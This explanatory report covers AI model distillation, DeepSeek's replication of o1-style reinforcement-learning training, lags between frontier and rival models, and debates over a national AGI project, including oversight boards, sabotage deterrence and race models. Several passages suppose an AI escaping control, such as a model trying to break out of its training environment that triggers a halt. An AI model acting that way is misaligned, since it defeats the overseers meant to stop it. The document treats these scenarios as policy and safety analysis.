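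To measure the gain from distillation, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and none appears to have published such a test. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi came from distillation rather than its developers' own work. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about how far companies such as Moonshot depend on distillation.

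The uncertainty matters because the US administration was reportedly considering sanctions over distillation in July 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both called it stealing. Sanctions that stopped distillation would slow a company that depended on it but do little to one whose progress came mainly from its own research.

Anthropic uses its findings to defend US export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It argues that rapid Chinese progress does not prove the controls are failing, because the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. This is reasonable, although Anthropic has not measured how much of the progress depends on them. But its evidence also implies that chip controls alone delay a company less than they seem to if distillation gives it abilities that would otherwise take far more computing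 power to develop.

A model that a government keeps for its own staff is much harder to distil than Claude, because outsiders can't query it. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly list a model's outputs among the things an SL5 network must protect. A commercial developer can't withhold the answers it sells. Anthropic says it is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers, but it had reported no results as of February.

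### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI tried to prevent one kind of distillation when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, but users saw only a summary of it and the final answer. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full reasoning. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the training, and it showed users R1's reasoning.

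When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason, and that results improved with more training and with more time to think about each question. It also published the full reasoning for a few sample problems. It did not disclose the training problems, the rewards, the exact algorithm or the size of the model.

Other useful pieces were already public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that large models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek itself had published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

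1. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer software can check, such as a sum or a computer program.
2. The software gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. (DeepSeek added a smaller rule about the format of the answer.)
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt scores +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58.
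4. The software adjusts the weights to make the words of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely. It then repeats the process with new problems.

DeepSeek first applied this to a base model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME and learned to write longer solutions and check its own work. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and more training on examples.

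Outsiders had to guess at the rest of OpenAI's method. Many suspected that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps or had a second model grade each step. DeepSeek tried both approaches and reported that neither worked well enough to use in its main training. The public still doesn't know how much OpenAI relied on them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen's statement is strong evidence of replication because OpenAI had reason to play it down.

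The main dispute is whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs. Days after the release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from copies of OpenAI's reasoning. But it acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly.

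Distillation from o1 is a poor explanation of DeepSeek's training method. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have collected much of it through ordinary use of the model, and R1-Zero's main training required only problems and a way to check the answers. In January 2025 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used similar training to teach a very small model a number puzzle, and reported spending less than $30. The model learned to try possible solutions and check them. This supports DeepSeek's claim that the method works without reasoning taken from another model, although one puzzle is far easier than the range of problems R1 can solve.

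R1-Zero started from a strong base model, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much of that model's strength came from text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could have rebuilt the reasoning method independently and still have gained something from distillation.

Other companies reached similar results at almost the same time. DeepSeek had shown an early version of R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba released a reasoning model the following week, and Google did so in December. Moonshot announced one on the same day as the full R1, with its own paper on reinforcement learning. As with public-key encryption, several groups were working on a problem that already looked important. The AI companies also knew from o1 that the approach worked, an advantage the academic cryptographers did not have.

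### How long the secrecy lasted

R1 followed o1-preview by 130 days, but other starting dates are just as defensible. In its paper, DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 from 17 December 2024. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME and that version of o1 scored 79.2. Measured from that date, OpenAI's lead on this test was about five weeks.

OpenAI found the method before it released o1, but it is unclear how long before. In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some school mathematics problems. In July 2024 it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, the name the press used for o1 before its release. If Q* already used the central idea, OpenAI kept that idea secret for at least 14 months before DeepSeek published its version, but the period was shorter if OpenAI found the important part later.

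Broader measurements from 2026 show lags similar to the four months between o1-preview and R1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on cyber tasks and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the leading models. Such studies generally measure the time between a leading model first reaching a certain level of performance and another model matching it.

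The estimates help judge how long stolen weights would remain valuable. If a free model will match a stolen one in four months, the thief gains about four months of exclusive use, or somewhat more if the model is used for hacking. A company might spend years preparing an SL5 building to protect leads of that length. This could still be worthwhile if the model can speed up AI research, which is the main reason Thiergart and colleagues give for SL5. A few months' lead would then help the thief develop its next model. SL5 would be harder to justify for a model only slightly better than those already available.

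Benchmarks may understate the lag, since a developer can prepare a model for well-known tests without making it equally good at other work. Release dates can understate it too, because a company may test a model privately for six months before selling it, or give its best model only to selected partners. Two Chinese models are also a small sample, and cyber tasks are only one kind of work.

Even an exact figure for the lag between two products would not measure how long a secret lasted. The three hypothetical cases below count months from the day a company discovers a new training method. In each case, the company releases its product in month 12 and a rival releases an equally good one in month 16.

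| What the rival does | When the rival learns the method | Lag between products | How long the method stays secret from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the method after seeing the product | Month 14 | 4 months | 14 months |
| Finds the method early but waits for chips | Month 5 | 4 months | 5 months |
| Trains on the product's answers | Never | 4 months | Indefinitely |

A rival may also match the product with a completely different method, or simply by using more computing power. The original method could then stay secret for years but would no longer give the company a lead. A comparison of open and closed models can also miss that a secret has spread, because another company's closed model may already use the method while the best open models do not.

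Outsiders will probably rebuild the central idea of a method like the one behind o1 within about four months of seeing a product that uses it, and about a year after its discovery. This estimate rests largely on one well-documented case, in which many capable teams were looking for the answer and much of the groundwork was public. It is a poor guide to methods that customers can't see at work, such as a cheaper way to train an ordinary model, because outsiders might not know there was anything to look for. This happened with the attack on ciphers that IBM and the NSA kept secret for sixteen years.

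A rival's products can also continue to lag after it has learned the secret. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a leading model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, Transformer reports. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If he is right, DeepSeek could know exactly how an American company trained its latest model and still be unable to train an equal for some time. A government that looked only at the lag might credit its secrecy rules with a delay caused by the chip shortage.

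## The proposed national project to build advanced AI

A national project would gather a country's most advanced AI research into one programme under government direction. Its usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Supporters hope that a single guarded programme would protect its model weights and methods from the theft and copying that private companies face. Critics think it would provoke foreign rivals and give a few officials too much power.

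### Who has proposed one

The idea of a national project to build advanced AI predates ChatGPT. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked when a government could reach AGI much sooner by spending heavily. At their peak, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output, equal to some $80 billion a year in 2020. Levin and Maas argued that money helps only once researchers understand a problem well enough to divide it among many teams. The United States could not have built an atomic bomb by 1935 on any budget, because the basic physics was still missing.

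Levin and Maas thought spending on this scale was effectively beyond private companies. But in January 2025 Microsoft alone announced plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year. A government therefore has less to offer financially than it once did. It can still offer secrecy, faster permits for power stations, and the authority to make competitors work together.

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its aircraft makers than to a state seizure of the companies, with a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also called for long-term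 contracts for AI and cloud companies and top priority for their supplies.

In his November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, President Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission combines the national laboratories' data and supercomputers into a platform for scientific research. It does not adopt the plan for a national project to build advanced AI, and companies still build their own frontier models.

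By 2026 some people wanted public ownership for other reasons. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. It also cites reports that senior administration officials had held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shares or profit-sharing. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

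These proposals deal with ownership, which is separate from custody. If the government owned half of OpenAI's shares, the company could still sell its models to anyone. A secret project could also run on privately owned computers under contract.

The R Street Institute opposes all of these proposals because competition tests many ideas at once, whereas officials would have to choose which technical approaches to support. DeepSeek, for example, matched OpenAI's o1 without the tree search that many outsiders thought o1 relied on. A national project could also test several methods, but nobody outside it could pursue one that its leaders had rejected.

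### What the project would hold

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed design, drawing on interviews with experts on AI safety and governance. It takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. In its scenario, the government controls the model weights, the research and the data centres, and may draft many of the companies' staff. The data centres have no connection to outside networks.

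The Defense Production Act might let the government compel companies to accept contracts and control the supply of computing power. That could amount to a ban on large training runs elsewhere, without formal nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether the act reaches so far, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. She proposes seven safety features:

1. Reporting: technical teams report to leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
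2. Pauses: any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but a longer halt needs approval from more senior people.
3. A board: civilian technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, decide whether to train a larger model or use a new one inside the project.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks the project's precautions, while another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
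5. A geopolitics division: analysts follow rivals' progress and plan for crises, including threats of war, stolen weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project.
6. Verification research: a separate group, with looser security, develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty.
7. A plan for automated research: the board limits how much authority AI systems receive and how far they may speed up the work.

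Suppose an engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. She tells a designated colleague, who stops the run. He has no contact with the model, so it can't persuade him to let the run continue. The engineer might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and if her concern looks credible, it goes to the board.

To move to the next stage, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to proceed. A supermajority of the board must accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

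Her design therefore conflicts with the commission's reason for wanting a project. A president who started one to beat China would have to obey a board that kept stopping it. She proposes that presidents nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them, as they do for the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. But the nuclear board can only make recommendations, and Trump's dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 shows that legal protections may not stop a determined president from firing officials.

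Automation would make oversight even harder. If automated researchers made the project's work 30 times faster, she estimates, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. She therefore wants a fixed limit on the speed-up, which would again delay the project.

### The case for one guarded project

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the claim that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what this would require. The new system would have to improve military power very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up with projects of their own. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding every missile submarine or blocking the orders to fire.

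Both conditions seem possible but hard to meet. Even if an AI system designed an excellent missile defence, a country would still need factories to build it, and rivals would have time to react. If AI instead spreads through the economy as electricity did, a country can stay strong by using it widely, without being the first to build the best model. Its government might still want a secure supply of good models, but it would have less reason to race for superintelligence.

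The claim that companies can't protect their work from foreign states has better support. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching its highest security level would probably require government help. Officials could vet staff, share intelligence and pay for secure buildings while leaving the companies in control of their models. State ownership wouldn't guarantee secrecy, as the spies at Los Alamos showed, and it wouldn't stop outsiders from working out a method themselves.

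Supporters also argue that one project would be safer than several. Companies may cut their tests short because a competitor is about to release a model. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one standard for when to stop. No domestic competitor could then gain by ignoring it. A single project would also have fewer copies of its weights to guard.

That benefit is limited to the race inside the country. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other malicious groups, and today's private development as high-risk. They rate both as high-risk for loss of control, and the national project as more likely to lead to war or lock in a harmful regime. These ratings are judgements from an organisation that wants a halt. If they are right, a national project may keep dangerous models away from malicious groups but make conflict between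 states more likely.

### Rivals, sabotage and war

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known argument about sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to interfere if it sees a rival approaching AI dominance, first by spying, then with cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The threat alone might discourage each side from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they warn that a US Manhattan Project for AI would invite such attacks.

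For this deterrence to work, Barnett and Scher explain, security must be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the weights but poor enough for foreign governments to see the project's progress and disrupt it. A project that reached RAND's highest security level would protect its weights well, but that same security might undermine the deterrence.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would put other countries at America's mercy, as the project's supporters assume, China and Russia would have good reason to take great risks to stop it. They can keep up by copying the project if their spying works, but may attack if it doesn't. They might expect a limited attack on data centres or chip factories not to escalate, which would make it more tempting.

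A race could also make existing disputes more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

One reply is that nuclear weapons would deter the attack. The air strikes on nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 all hit countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered preventive war against the early Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but did not start one. These cases suggest that a missile strike on an American data centre is unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a cyberattack that corrupts a training run, because the victim might mistake it for an ordinary fault.

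If starting a project is so dangerous, governments might prefer to agree that nobody starts one. Whether they could keep that agreement depends on what each would gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma and give it illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back. Holding back gives the United States 10p on average, while racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. With these payoffs, holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, so p needs to be only above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent.

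This result depends on the value of 2 given to racing alone. If that value were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that China would hold back before doing the same. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would be better off holding back. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy. A leader who thinks engineers can control superintelligence would choose a much higher number.

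Even a leader who shared their fears might race if the trust were missing. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, with equally bad results. It races because that seems less risky.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Like the payoffs above, such a model turns part of a disagreement about character and trust into one about the size of the danger, which governments can at least investigate.

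### Power in one set of hands

A successful project would also threaten the country that ran it. An AI system strong enough to defeat foreign armies could overpower domestic opponents too. Katzke and Futerman point out that the advantage would belong to a small group, such as a company, a project's leaders or part of the security services, and would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, have made the fullest case against centralisation on these grounds. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, tentatively concluded that several projects would probably be better than one. When several organisations have similar AI systems, each can limit the others' power, and customers and officials can turn to another supplier. In later work on coups, Davidson and colleagues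 added that a leader who now needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate might need far fewer if AI systems could do their jobs.

Outside projects also provide evidence by letting people compare models. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic responded by showing that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. If one secret project had held all the capable models, nobody outside it could have made that comparison.

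A few companies already control the most advanced models, and voters can't remove their chief executives, so supporters can reply that private power is hardly better. This is a fair criticism of the present arrangement, but it doesn't justify a single project, because the state can regulate several companies from outside. If it ran the only project, it would be regulating itself, and much of the evidence would be classified.

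Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from her study, though her plans for responding to an internal coup mention emergency shutdowns and military intervention. Military intervention would work only if the soldiers called in were not working for the plotters. The project could also train its models to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers are supposed to do. But its leaders would control that training, so someone independent would have to check that they had not changed it.

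### Safety research behind the fence

Many researchers who study how AI systems fail work at universities and small nonprofits. They could retrain model weights themselves, which is how they found that "unlearned" models keep knowledge they seem to have lost. A secret project would stop them from testing its best models, and its own staff could not publish the failures they found. Engineers at another laboratory might then repeat a dangerous mistake that the project's staff already understood, much as plant workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium without knowing how much was safe.

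Researchers from competing companies now keep their methods from each other, but inside a secret national project they could compare results every week. Los Alamos gained a lot from its colloquium, where scientists shared their work. Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate teams to pursue different safety methods and meet regularly. She would also recruit board members from independent research groups.

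The project's effect on safety research would depend on how tightly it compartmentalised its work and how many outside experts could get clearances. Publishing safety methods while keeping training methods secret would help, but the two often overlap. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a commercial product and as a weapon.

### A model of the race

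In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
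- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, while at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when μ is larger. At μ = 1, a team can overcome even the largest gap in skill by dropping all its precautions, but at μ = 4 it often can't.

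Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, neither of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose s = 0.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of disaster is now 0.01 higher, so it loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

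Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with e = 1:

| Maximum capability, μ | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A single race shows why knowledge can be dangerous. Let μ = 2, and suppose Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B 1.2. If they know nothing, both choose full safety, and A wins without risk.

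If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that figure. A weak team takes more risk because it doesn't expect to win otherwise, whereas a strong one has more to lose. A chooses 0.75 and B 0.6. A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.

If A and B know each other's capabilities, A can see that B is only 0.3 behind. Suppose A chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0.6. B will beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.6, since it gets nothing if A succeeds. A therefore has to cut its safety level, and B can respond by cutting again. This stops only when A's safety level falls to 0.3, because B could then match A's score only by taking no precautions. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 70 per cent.

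Knowledge helps when the teams are far apart in capability. If A has 1.8 and B has 0.4, A can see that B has no chance and choose full safety. If A knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 and accept a 10 per cent risk. At μ = 2 and e = 1, full knowledge is still worse on average, because it adds more risk in close races than it removes in uneven ones. With less enmity the result can reverse. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both know everything.

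The model gives some support to merging companies into one project. At μ = 2 and e = 1, with full knowledge, the risk falls from 67 per cent with five teams to 42 per cent with two. But companies in one country probably dislike each other less than rival governments do. Five teams with e = 0.5 face a risk of 45 per cent, so if the merger produces two national teams with e = 1, the risk falls by only 3 percentage points.

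### When knowing more makes a race safer

The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change that rule so that a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity.) The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If two states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent at m = 1, and to 73 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the older model.

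Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when m is high, it is more dangerous for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, but that it is safer otherwise. At lower m, a small lead does little to decide who wins, so two states that discover they are close gain little by cutting safety. States that discover they are far apart still feel less pressure to cut safety, and this outweighs the added danger from states that discover they are close.

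They expect m to be low when developing a technology requires searching through many uncertain ideas, and high when it means improving something engineers already understand. AI fits both descriptions, because training a larger model by known methods is fairly predictable, but finding the method behind a new kind of reasoning model involves more luck. The case for openness between rival projects may therefore weaken as the remaining problems shift from research to engineering.

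Both models also assume that states start with a reasonable idea of the range of possible capabilities, but governments can be badly wrong about that. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the American effort to build one in the Second World War, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep its analysts of foreign progress separate from its builders, who would benefit from exaggerating that progress. Accurate information can make a government slow down if it would otherwise overestimate its rival.

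### Could a secret project stay hidden?

A foreign intelligence service could look for a secret project through its chips, electricity, buildings and staff. A project with one million AI chips, each needing 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, would draw 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of one and a half typical nuclear reactors. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and detect the heat. Suppliers would know about the chip orders. Katzke and Futerman conclude that China would probably realise if the United States were close to superintelligence.

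Instead of building a new site, however, a government could take over part of a known commercial data centre. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that a project could secretly support private companies and spread its computing over many places. Foreign analysts would then see the same buildings and electricity use as before. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, even inspectors inside could not tell from physical traces which computations the chips had run. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

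Recruitment is harder to hide. Several hundred well-known researchers would leave their posts or stop attending conferences, and some would tell their families why. Levin and Maas thought that a secret American or Chinese project would at least have started persistent rumours. Missing papers, which alerted Georgii Flerov in 1942, would be a weaker clue in AI today because many company researchers already publish little. A government that recruited whole teams and left them in their usual offices would leave even fewer signs.

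A large national project would probably not stay secret for years, but it might hide how far it had got. Rivals who knew about the project but not its progress would have to plan for the worst and would have trouble deciding when sabotage was worth the risk.

The same difference affects any agreement between states. Satellites could help enforce a limit on new data centres of a certain size. Inspectors would need access to existing data centres to check what they are doing, or devices in the chips that report or block certain uses. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND estimate that such devices might take several years to develop and deploy, though according to another proposal, about 18 months of concerted work should produce convincing prototypes.

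Inspection can also reveal too much. A country might refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that also runs its military models. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters separate from computers that do military work, so that inspectors can visit the clusters without seeing the military work. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a similar problem in 1988, when they tested ways to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions.

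Imperfect checks may still be enough if both sides badly want to avoid a race, as in the trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, reaches a more pessimistic result. When disaster is likely enough compared with profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals do. If the firms can't monitor one another well, each keeps racing in the hope that the others will stop first. Two governments might do the same if neither could tell whether the other had paused.

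*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leading country shares other technical discoveries with its rival, and the rival agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Such a pact would require a national project to share some of its knowledge, which might be hard for a project built for total secrecy.

Any limit based on large data centres would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the required computing power every year, a project that first needed 1.5 gigawatts would need about 47 megawatts after five years. An ordinary commercial data centre can draw that much, so inspectors would have to watch far more sites to stay as confident that nobody was cheating.
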